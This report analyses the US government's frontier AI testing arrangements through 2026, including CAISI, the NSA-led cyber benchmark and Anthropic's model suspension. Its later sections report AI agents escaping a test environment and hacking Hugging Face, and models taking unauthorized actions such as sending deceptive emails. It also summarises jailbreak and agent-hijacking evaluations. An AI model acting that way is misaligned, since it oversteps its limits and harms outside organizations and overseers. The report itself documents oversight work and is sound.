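In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. He did not mention the taskforce, which kept its name, and CAISI replaced the institute as its chair. NIST later wrote, in a note added to its 2024 launch announcement, that the group had "continued to expand" under CAISI. NSM-25 stayed in force for another year, so the NSA and the Energy Department kept the same testing orders.

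### What Lutnick kept and what he changed

Most of the duties Lutnick gave CAISI in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) were the institute's old ones, though he presented the change as a break with the past. He said that for too long people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". Under the statement, CAISI was to sign voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified tests for national-security risks, and work on test methods with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies. The institute has since been renamed CAISSI, and NIST's page for it repeats these duties almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

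Biden had already assigned the institute all three of Lutnick's examples of "demonstrable risks" (cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons), plus the risk of models acting on their own, which Lutnick left out. Lutnick did not define "demonstrable", but he probably meant a risk that testers can show with a current model, such as by having it break into a practice server, rather than one they can support only with arguments. His list was open-ended, so CAISI could still test for autonomy.

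It is harder to tell whether the taskforce's own focus narrowed. Lutnick was describing CAISI's tests, and the Energy Department was responsible for nuclear testing. He also left the health department off his list of partners, but NIH was still a member of the taskforce in March 2026.

The main addition was Lutnick's instruction that CAISI study adversaries' AI systems, including how capable they are, how widely people use them, and whether they contain backdoors (hidden features that give an outsider control). He also wanted CAISI to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. CAISI therefore both tests American models and promotes them. When NIST introduced CAISI to its advisory committee in March 2026, it listed five focus areas, starting with the adoption of AI at home and of American AI abroad, and none was specifically for misuse testing.

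### The AI Action Plan

In *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), released seven weeks after Lutnick's announcement, the Trump administration recommended that CAISI lead tests of frontier models "in collaboration with other agencies with relevant expertise in CBRNE and cyber risks". CBRNE stands for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The recommendation broadened CAISI's assignment by restoring the nuclear and radiological risks missing from Lutnick's examples and adding explosives.

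The White House argued that American models are ahead of all others, so their dangers are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. On this view, testing an American model also gives an early estimate of what foreign models will be able to do. People who defend networks or guard dangerous materials can use the result even if the American company's safeguards work perfectly.

The White House's recommendations on national-security testing describe an arrangement nearly the same as the taskforce, though they don't name it. In its March 2026 presentation, NIST listed the taskforce under the plan's call to "build, maintain, and update" national-security evaluations. Carrying out Trump's plan probably helped the taskforce survive, since the institute had founded it to carry out Biden's memorandum. Biden had set deadlines in days, but the White House set none for these recommendations.

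In *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a January hearing, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee also described CAISI as the lead on national-security risks from frontier models.

### Safeguard tests with Anthropic and OpenAI

CAISI evidently kept testing with the companies through the reorganization. Anthropic gave CAISI and the UK's AISI early versions of its constitutional classifiers, programs that detect and block attempts to get past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both institutes tested them on models including Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 before release. Anthropic released Opus 4 twelve days before Lutnick announced the reorganization and Opus 4.1 two months after.

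The testers received versions of the models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. They found several weaknesses, one of which led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of patching them.

CAISI also tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. It had early access to the product before testing the released version in July 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two previously unknown flaws CAISI found that, under some conditions, could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

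CAISI's testers at first thought the two flaws were useless to an attacker and discovered otherwise only after more analysis. With only a few days of access, they might have reported both as harmless.

The British institute handled the biological part of the work with OpenAI. From May 2025 it tested ChatGPT Agent's and GPT-5's safeguards against biological misuse, and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses.

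Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentioned the taskforce or any American agency besides CAISI in its account of these tests. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) doesn't mention them either, and credits the work to CAISI and UK AISI. Anthropic praised governments' expertise in intelligence analysis and threat modeling, some of which may have come from the security agencies, but it was writing about the British government as well as the American one.

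The companies chose which findings to describe, and they had already dealt with the flaws they described in detail. Their accounts are good evidence that CAISI could still find serious problems after June 2025, but little evidence about any problems that remained.

### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI began publishing evaluations of Chinese models in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more software-engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

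The differences in security were larger. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that model were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. The second result matters more to a business that might build a product on DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) acknowledges that a determined attacker can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards anyway.

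CAISI also measured how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. The Action Plan had called for this, but it has little to do with weapons or hacking.

In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on eight capability benchmarks. It was the most capable Chinese model at its release, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, but it scored only 40 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. DeepSeek V3.1 scored the same, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 73.5 percent and its open-weight model, gpt-oss, scored 49.5 percent.

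By spring 2026 CAISI was estimating how many months Chinese models were behind. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put the gap at about eight months, based on results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The method comes from school testing, where examiners estimate a student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

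1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI converts θ to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

The formula gives each model a single level of ability, but the gap between the models varied widely by subject. CAISI published separate scores for nine benchmarks. On the three mathematics tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 to 100 percent, so those tests were almost too easy to distinguish the models. On a hard set of hacking challenges, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored an estimated 32 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent. CAISI weighted the five subjects equally, so cyber ability made up only a fifth of the overall figure. The cyber score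 is therefore more useful for judging hacking ability than the overall eight-month gap.

Lutnick had made political use of CAISI's 2025 DeepSeek results, citing them as proof that "American AI dominates", but CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro carefully. It chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that the model was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Independent testing mattered because DeepSeek's own figures had put the model level with American models that were only two months old.

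CAISI published two more evaluations in July 2026, after the June halt on publishing them. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June and was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released only about four months earlier, in February. GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop working cyberattacks.

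CAISI and UK AISI tested Moonshot's next model together, within a week of its release. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results from two tests:

- **Flaws in Chrome:** The testers gave Kimi K3 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. It never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious kind of success. The strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.
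- **A simulated company network:** Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

NIST concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone tells it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is weaker evidence of how the model would perform against well-protected companies.

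Other American agencies had only a small documented part in these evaluations. For the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI built some private benchmarks with universities and "other federal agencies", which NIST did not name. The taskforce is an obvious place for such work, since its members promised to develop benchmarks together. NIST did not mention involvement by any other American agency in its summaries of the later evaluations. In its March 2026 presentation, it listed the Chinese evaluations separately from the "national security evaluations" that CAISI coordinates with other agencies. It is therefore safest to credit the published evaluations to CAISI, with British help on Kimi K3.

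### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering more oversight of AI models, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called it a sharp change from an approach that had put rapid innovation first. The change was smaller for CAISI because it had already been testing other companies' models.

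The table compares NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, with its August 2024 announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. NIST only outlined the agreements each time, so they may include terms that are missing from the table.

| Subject | August 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic | May 2026: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
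|---|---|---|
| Access | Major new models, before and after release | Evaluation before release, assessment afterward |
| Versions with weaker safeguards | Not mentioned | Developers "frequently" provide them |
| Classified testing | Not mentioned | The agreements support it |
| Other US agencies | Not mentioned | May join evaluations; give feedback through the taskforce |
| UK AISI | Helps with feedback to the companies | Not mentioned |
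| Stated purpose | Evaluate and reduce safety risks | Assess capabilities, improve security, track international competition |

Under the May 2026 agreements, companies promise testers access to their models before and after release, as in 2024. NIST did not specify how many days testers get before a release or which models a company has to offer. Access after release is useful because companies keep changing their products.

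NIST wrote that developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, but it did not describe this as a requirement. The news report *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* said that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to provide such models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to similar terms in 2024. NIST had not announced either commitment. The practice is certainly older than the May agreements, since Anthropic gave the institutes unprotected models in 2025. According to NIST, by March 2026 CAISI's memoranda also waived companies' terms of service so that testers could try to break safeguards, which could get an ordinary user's account closed.

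CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, so the agreements' term on classified settings is presumably for the NSA, the Energy Department and other agencies with secure facilities. It could save them from negotiating separately with each company, as the NNSA had done with Anthropic. But NIST did not say where the models would run, who would control the copies, or whether any classified test had taken place under an agreement.

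NIST wrote that evaluators from across government "may participate in evaluations and regularly provide feedback" through the taskforce. This is the clearest public link between the taskforce and tests of companies' models, but it is weak evidence of joint testing. "May participate" means only that they are allowed to take part, and an agency could provide regular feedback by commenting on CAISI's results at a meeting without using the model. NIST did not give an example of a test that another agency had joined.

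CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. That is about two a month if NIST counted from the August 2024 agreements, or between three and four if it counted from June 2025. NIST did not define an evaluation, so tests of three versions of one model could count as one evaluation or three. It is also unclear whether the figure includes Chinese models, though NIST gave it right after describing what the agreements allow, which suggests that it does not.

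Very little of this work is public. By that date the institute and CAISI appear to have published two joint tests with Britain and three evaluations of Chinese models. Even if all five count toward the total, they are less than an eighth of it.

NIST wrote that the agreements support "voluntary product improvements" and did not mention any power to delay a release. It also described the agreements as flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI, which might let the parties add new tests without renegotiating.

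CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that both partnerships were "ongoing". Anthropic's testing agreement was therefore still in effect despite President Trump's February order that agencies stop using its technology, though CAISI may have done little testing of Claude in the meantime.

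Counting these two companies, CAISI had agreements with five leading American developers. One of the three new partners may have signed before the announcement. In March, NIST listed "3 MOUs with Frontier labs, UK AISI, GSA" (MOUs are memoranda of understanding). This could mean three memoranda with AI companies, one more than NIST had announced, or three in total across the labs, UK AISI and GSA.

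### Who belonged by May 2026

The day before it announced the new agreements, NIST said "more than 10 agencies" were taking part. The most recent list of members by name, in a March NIST presentation, has six entries: CAISI, Homeland Security (including CISA), the Energy and Defense departments, the NSA and NIH. Counting CISA and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office separately makes eight. At least three agencies are therefore unnamed, unless NIST counted some of the Energy Department's laboratories as agencies. The White House science office and other intelligence agencies are plausible candidates because Lutnick told CAISI to work with them, but there is no public confirmation that either takes part.

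The news report *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* wrongly called the taskforce new in May 2026, when it was almost 18 months old. The reporter may have first learned of it from the announcement of the company agreements, where NIST mentioned it without saying when it was formed.

According to NIST, CAISI evaluates the companies' models, and people from other agencies may take part. The same report mistakenly says the taskforce evaluates them. This would credit the taskforce with CAISI's 40 evaluations, which the public evidence does not support.

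### The main route into government testing

In May 2026, CAISI was almost certainly the main way for an AI company to have the government test a model before release. It had agreements with five leading developers and had completed many evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic had independently described extensive work with it. No other agency had announced anything comparable, although the NSA could have been testing models in secret.

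The evidence for the taskforce's role is weaker. NIST called CAISI a "central hub" for testing across the government and presented the taskforce as the way it brought in other agencies' experts. This account is plausible, because CAISI needed their knowledge and had no other known group for bringing them in. But nearly all the evidence comes from NIST, which has an interest in making its own office look central. Apart from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's 2024 article about joining the taskforce, members have published almost nothing about their work on it.

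CAISI could also get help from outside the taskforce. By March 2026 it had research or data agreements with Scale AI, the think tank RAND, SecureBio, Carnegie Mellon University and others, some of which gave it access to private benchmarks. These partners could supply much of the unclassified expertise in chemistry, biology and hacking. The taskforce's members were hardest to replace as sources of classified information about weapons and attackers.

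Testing AI models for nuclear risks was arranged separately. In 2025, a company that wanted a classifier like the one in Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* would have gone directly to the NNSA, not CAISI. The classified-testing term in the May agreements could have combined the two processes, but there is no public evidence that it did.

Agencies also tested models for their own use. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, announced a partnership with CAISI to develop better ways of testing AI systems before agencies adopt them. The partnership supports USAi, GSA's AI platform for federal employees. CAISI was again the technical partner, but this testing was meant to assess whether a product suits government work, and the taskforce had no announced part in it.

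The most consequential government intervention that spring came from the White House, which opposed Anthropic's plan to give 70 more organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, in addition to the roughly 50 that already had it. The White House objected on national-security grounds and because it doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both those users and the government, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. CAISI or the taskforce may have supplied evidence for the national-security objection, but nobody has said so publicly.

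The division of work changed again within weeks. On 2 June President Trump put the NSA in charge of classified cyber testing, and by early August the White House had finalized a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

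## The June 2026 orders that put the NSA in charge of classified cyber testing

*Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) cites a May 2026 Washington Post report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate AI models. President Trump settled much of that dispute on 2 June by signing Executive Order 14409, about two months after Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview. On 5 June he repealed NSM-25, the memorandum NIST had cited when it launched the taskforce.

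The NSA had already been under orders to do classified cyber testing since October 2024. Trump's June 2026 orders added a threshold, the power to decide which models cross it, and a way for companies to bring unreleased models to the security agencies. Until then, CAISI had handled most dealings with the companies.

### Who designs the test

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three officials 60 days to produce a classified process for benchmarking models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary framework for developers. The three were the Treasury Secretary, the Defense Secretary (acting through the NSA's director) and the Homeland Security Secretary (acting through CISA's director). They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science and technology adviser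 and the Commerce Secretary (acting through NIST's director), and could coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate".

The Treasury is an odd choice to help lead this work, since it was not a founding member of the taskforce and isn't known for testing AI models. The most likely explanation is concern about banks. Trump also put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money to run the clearinghouse in 2027.

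Trump's order reduced Commerce's role in cyber testing. Biden had told the NSA to coordinate its cyber tests with Commerce's AI Safety Institute. Under Trump's order, NIST can comment on the benchmark's design, but it is not among the offices the NSA's director must consult before making a determination about a model.

The order does not mention CAISI or the taskforce. Two taskforce members, the NSA and CISA, help lead the work, and the Energy Department could join as one of the "other agencies". Some of the same people may therefore work on both the order and the taskforce, but they have no instruction to carry out the order as a taskforce.

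### How a model becomes "covered"

The three departments develop the benchmark together, but the NSA's director makes the final determination. The director must first consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, others from the Defense Department.

The wording is somewhat unclear about what the director determines. The preceding sentence is about setting the threshold, so "such a determination" could refer to that alone. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) takes it to mean deciding which systems meet the threshold, and the Federation of American Scientists thinks the director does both. Trump probably intended both, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for designating models.

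A model that crosses the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The public doesn't know where the threshold is, and the agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Breaking Defense (2026) reported an objection from Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, that a company can decline the program but "can't decline the label". He is right about released models, which the NSA can test much as any customer could. But the NSA needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, so a company can usually put off the label until launch. The order attaches no penalty to the label.

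The voluntary framework was to let developers do three things:

- ask the government whether a model they are still building would be covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- help the government choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. Suppose a company gives the government a model on 1 March, a group of power companies gets it on 31 March, and the public gets it on 30 April. The government would then have the model 60 days before the public. But 30 days is a maximum, so a company that offered only three days of early access would still be within the terms of the order.

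Trump also wrote that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This doesn't limit agencies' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The repeal of NSM-25

On 5 June Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". In its fact sheet, the White House called NSM-25 outdated and said it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". The new memorandum's addressees do not include the Commerce Secretary, whose department chairs the taskforce, or the health secretary, whose department includes NIH.

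NSPM-11 is mostly about how the military and intelligence agencies should buy and use AI, and its testing provisions serve that purpose. An agency buying a model wants to know whether it works reliably and whether the supplier could switch it off in a crisis. A model could pass tests for both and still help someone cause harm, which is the taskforce's concern.

Trump gave the Pentagon, acting through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI for national security. A separate plan for computing facilities had to include an AI test range. The NSA, the Energy Department and others also had to develop partnerships with willing companies. These partnerships, which could include joint red-teaming, come closest to the taskforce's work, but their purpose is to protect the companies' technology, for example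 from rivals that copy a model by training their own on its answers.

The table shows what happened to the testing duties in NSM-25, as far as the public texts reveal.

| Duty under NSM-25 | Status after 5 June 2026 |
|---|---|
| NSA: classified cyber tests | Replaced by the benchmark in EO 14409 |
| AI Safety Institute, later CAISI: unclassified tests before release | Lapsed as a presidential order; continues under the Commerce Secretary's 2025 instructions |
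| Energy Department: nuclear and radiological tests | Lapsed without a replacement |
| Energy, Homeland Security and the institute: classified chemical and biological testing | Lapsed without a replacement |
| Agencies that test a model for safety: share results with the institute within 30 days | Lapsed without a replacement |
| Institute and Energy Department: report to the President every year | Lapsed without a replacement |

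The work may have continued after the order lapsed. NSPM-11 leaves agencies' legal powers intact, and the NNSA had started red-teaming Claude six months before Biden ordered any nuclear tests. The NNSA still has its experts and controls weapons data, so it can probably carry on without a presidential order. Chemical and biological testing is more vulnerable, because the expertise is spread across several agencies and none is clearly responsible. Without a deadline or a named lead, each could reasonably leave the testing to the others.

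The end of the 30-day sharing rule may matter most to the taskforce. The rule had entitled CAISI, which chairs the taskforce, to see other agencies' results, subject to the limits on classified information. The NSA now has no evident duty to tell CAISI how a model did on the benchmark.

Trump also ordered a classified annex to NSPM-11, due by 3 September. He could have restored some of these duties there, so the losses may be smaller than the table shows.

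Two former officials disagree in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* about how much changed. Vinh Nguyen, once the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, writes that Biden sent frontier-model testing through NIST and that Trump has brought it "in-house". Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change. Nguyen is right that NIST has lost standing, but he overstates the contrast, since Biden had already assigned the classified tests to the NSA and the Energy Department.

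### What authority the taskforce still has

The repeal did not abolish the taskforce. NSM-25's public text does not mention it, and a working group is hard to describe as "associated guidance". The taskforce can still use as its basis Lutnick's June 2025 instruction that CAISI work with the security agencies and the AI Action Plan, which recommends such testing but doesn't order it. The May 2026 agreements with companies let evaluators from across the government give feedback through the taskforce.

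None of this requires agencies outside the Commerce Department to take part in the taskforce. Lutnick can direct CAISI but has no authority over the NSA or Los Alamos. Before June 2026, the other agencies had their own presidential orders to test AI models, and the taskforce was a convenient place to coordinate that work. Most of those orders are no longer in effect, so the agencies' continued participation depends on whether they find the meetings useful enough to keep sending experts.

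### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In its July 2026 explanation of the executive order, the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress weigh the voluntary scheme against the administration's other steps, such as an order that made Anthropic withdraw an advanced model. That order was an export-control directive that Anthropic received on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the executive order.

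Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. Claude Mythos 5 was a restricted version for vetted organizations, with some cyber safeguards removed. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. To comply, the company turned off both models for every customer.

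The government was apparently worried about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that Amazon researchers had found in Fable 5. Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter, so most of the public technical account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing the problem down.

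The directive most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a license for a particular activity. The department has often used this power to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, but never as broadly as in this directive.

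On 26 June the government let about 100 organizations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the remaining controls, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it said blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, Lutnick wrote that the company was also committed to working with the government on protocols and standards for security assessments.

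The suspension and the voluntary scheme are legally compatible, because Trump's ban on licensing applies only to section 3 of his order. But it is harder to call the scheme voluntary in practice, because any company deciding whether to join had just seen the Commerce Department force a competitor to withdraw its best product within hours. In late June, two White House offices also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request to an American company before a launch. OpenAI complied, but said it did not want government access reviews to become the long-term default.

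Anthropic wrote that it had worked with the US government, the British institute and others to test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. It didn't name the American agency, so it's unclear whether the taskforce took part. The testing didn't protect the company from a suspension. A developer might conclude from this that giving the government early access gains it nothing, or that it should build closer relations with officials who could shut it down.

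Commerce was the department that could compel a company to act, even though the order had reduced it to an adviser. The NSA was using Mythos 5 and was among the customers that lost access. This also complicates the idea that Trump had moved power from Commerce to the NSA.

### The August framework

A White House official told reporters that the administration had met the order's 1 August deadline, but would not describe the framework's contents or give a starting date, according to The Next Web. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that Anthropic was invited to a meeting about the tests on 4 August. The Information reported that OpenAI and Google were also invited. Meta and Nvidia also took part, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), and Forlini (2026) adds Microsoft.

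Nolan writes that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the White House announced no agreements. Both accounts could be true if the companies agreed at the meeting without signing anything.

Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from unnamed people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites them as saying that a covered model has to be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define the last two terms. During the review, the government would keep models in high-security environments and log who used them. Officials from several offices would take part, and they wanted models as close to release as possible.

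"Employees" would also have limited access to a model during the review. Nolan takes the word to mean the company's staff. That would be a serious restriction, since developers use their unreleased models every day. But Trump's order asked for protection against insider risk while the government has a model, so the rule may apply to government employees instead.

The metrics are secret, and the White House did not tell Rozen what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. Semafor reports that the framework is expected to resemble evaluations that were already under way, which would suggest a mix of hacking challenges, simulated networks and searches for real flaws. That mix is a guess, and the height of the threshold cannot be inferred from it.

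Trump's order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, yet the White House kept both private. Unclassified material isn't something "we are going to broadcast", an official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner also asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose the early access that its joint tests with CAISI depended on.

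As of early December 2026, neither the NSA nor any developer appears to have announced a designation. The order doesn't require the NSA to publish its decisions, so it could have designated the obvious candidates, Mythos 5 and OpenAI's Astra, without announcing it. On 27 August the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models". He named no participating company, and Defense One pointed out that his remarks did not establish that the program was fully running.

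### The case for the NSA

A threshold for dangerous hacking ability should depend on what attackers can already do. A model that can finish a 32-step attack adds little for a foreign intelligence service that has done the same for years, but it could greatly help a criminal group that usually gets stuck at step 10. The NSA watches both kinds of attacker and carries out intrusions itself. Without that knowledge, CAISI could measure the model's ability just as accurately and still set the threshold in the wrong place.

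Secrecy also makes the benchmark harder to defeat. Publishing the test would show adversaries which techniques the NSA considers difficult, and with a public threshold, a developer could adjust a model to score just below it. The NSA already has the cleared staff and secure computers to keep both secret.

The summer's accidents strengthened the argument for testing in secure facilities. Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI disclosed that an agent had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In the British institute's tests, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, including sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access. The NSA is used to working on isolated networks, so it should be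 less likely to make that mistake, but nobody outside the agency can check whether its test systems are better.

The focus on hacking is also practical, because testers can run many cyber tests within 30 days, whereas the laboratory trial of novices in Boston took eight weeks. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) argues that the order gives the government an "early look" at powerful models and more awareness of the risks. Even a few weeks' notice can help in cybersecurity, because defenders can use the model to find and patch flaws before attackers get it.

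These are good reasons for the NSA to write and run the classified test, but weaker ones for letting its director decide the result without having to consult NIST. A few NIST employees with clearances could review the evidence, and the taskforce's purpose was to bring cleared experts and machine-learning testers together.

### One official sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. Nobody outside the process has the authority and technical knowledge to catch a mistake. If the benchmark contained a faulty task, or if testers failed to get a model to perform at its best, the NSA might wrongly clear the model and never find out. The required consultations help a little, but the officials consulted may depend on the NSA's own analysis.

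The NSA could also benefit from using the models it judges. It has been using Mythos experimentally to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One. Early access to a better model would help with that work, so the agency has a reason to set the threshold low and bring in more models. Trump's order calls for limits on how the government uses a model during the review, and these could confine the NSA to testing. Because the framework is secret, companies outside the process can't tell whether they do.

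Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill for civilian oversight, argues that AI governance belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Smaller developers also object, telling Nolan that customers may come to prefer "government-approved" models from the large companies that took part. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expects designation to work as a classified intelligence function rather than through public rulemaking, in which companies could comment on a draft.

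Civilian leadership would not automatically bring openness, though. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing either. *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, mentions reports soon after Trump signed the order that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

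### What the scheme misses

Trump's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold even if it gave excellent advice on growing a virus. This may not exclude many models, because the leading general-purpose models tend to be good at both. The larger problem is that designation does not require any biological, chemical or nuclear testing. The government could have a model for 30 days and return it without testing what it can do with pathogens. The August framework refers more broadly to "national security risks", so officials may have room to test for other dangers, but since the repeal of NSM-25 no public presidential order has required them to.

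The government also depends on developers to volunteer. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The leading American companies have commercial and political reasons to stay on good terms with the White House, but Chinese developers don't. "China doesn't care about that," a person familiar with the discussions said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

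The White House also exempted open-weight models, although Trump's order did not distinguish between open and closed ones. The exemption fits with another policy. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross wants the rest of the world to adopt American open-source AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Anyone can test an open-weight model after its release, as CAISI has done with Chinese ones. But testing before release is more useful for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer can't withdraw an open model once it is released.

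Companies' internal use of new models is another gap. The America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 the top companies' undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the public frontier. If a company uses a model internally for two months and gives the government access for the last 30 days before release, nobody outside the company tests it for roughly the first month. The request for nearly finished models makes this gap harder to close. Internal models can also cause harm before release. An unreleased OpenAI model was partly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

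### Research centers as assessors

To separate the two roles, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as third-party assessors. These centers are nonprofit or university-run organizations that do long-term work for a government sponsor. The federation suggests four: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities, technical staff and Pentagon contracts. Their sponsors restrict outside work, so the centers would not depend on money from the developers whose models they assess.

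Under this plan, a center would assess the model and federal agencies would make the final decision. The government already approves cloud services in a similar way through its FedRAMP program. The federation concedes that adding another assessor would require more time and money but considers this manageable. Time could be the bigger difficulty, because the center's work would have to fit into the same 30 days as the NSA's.

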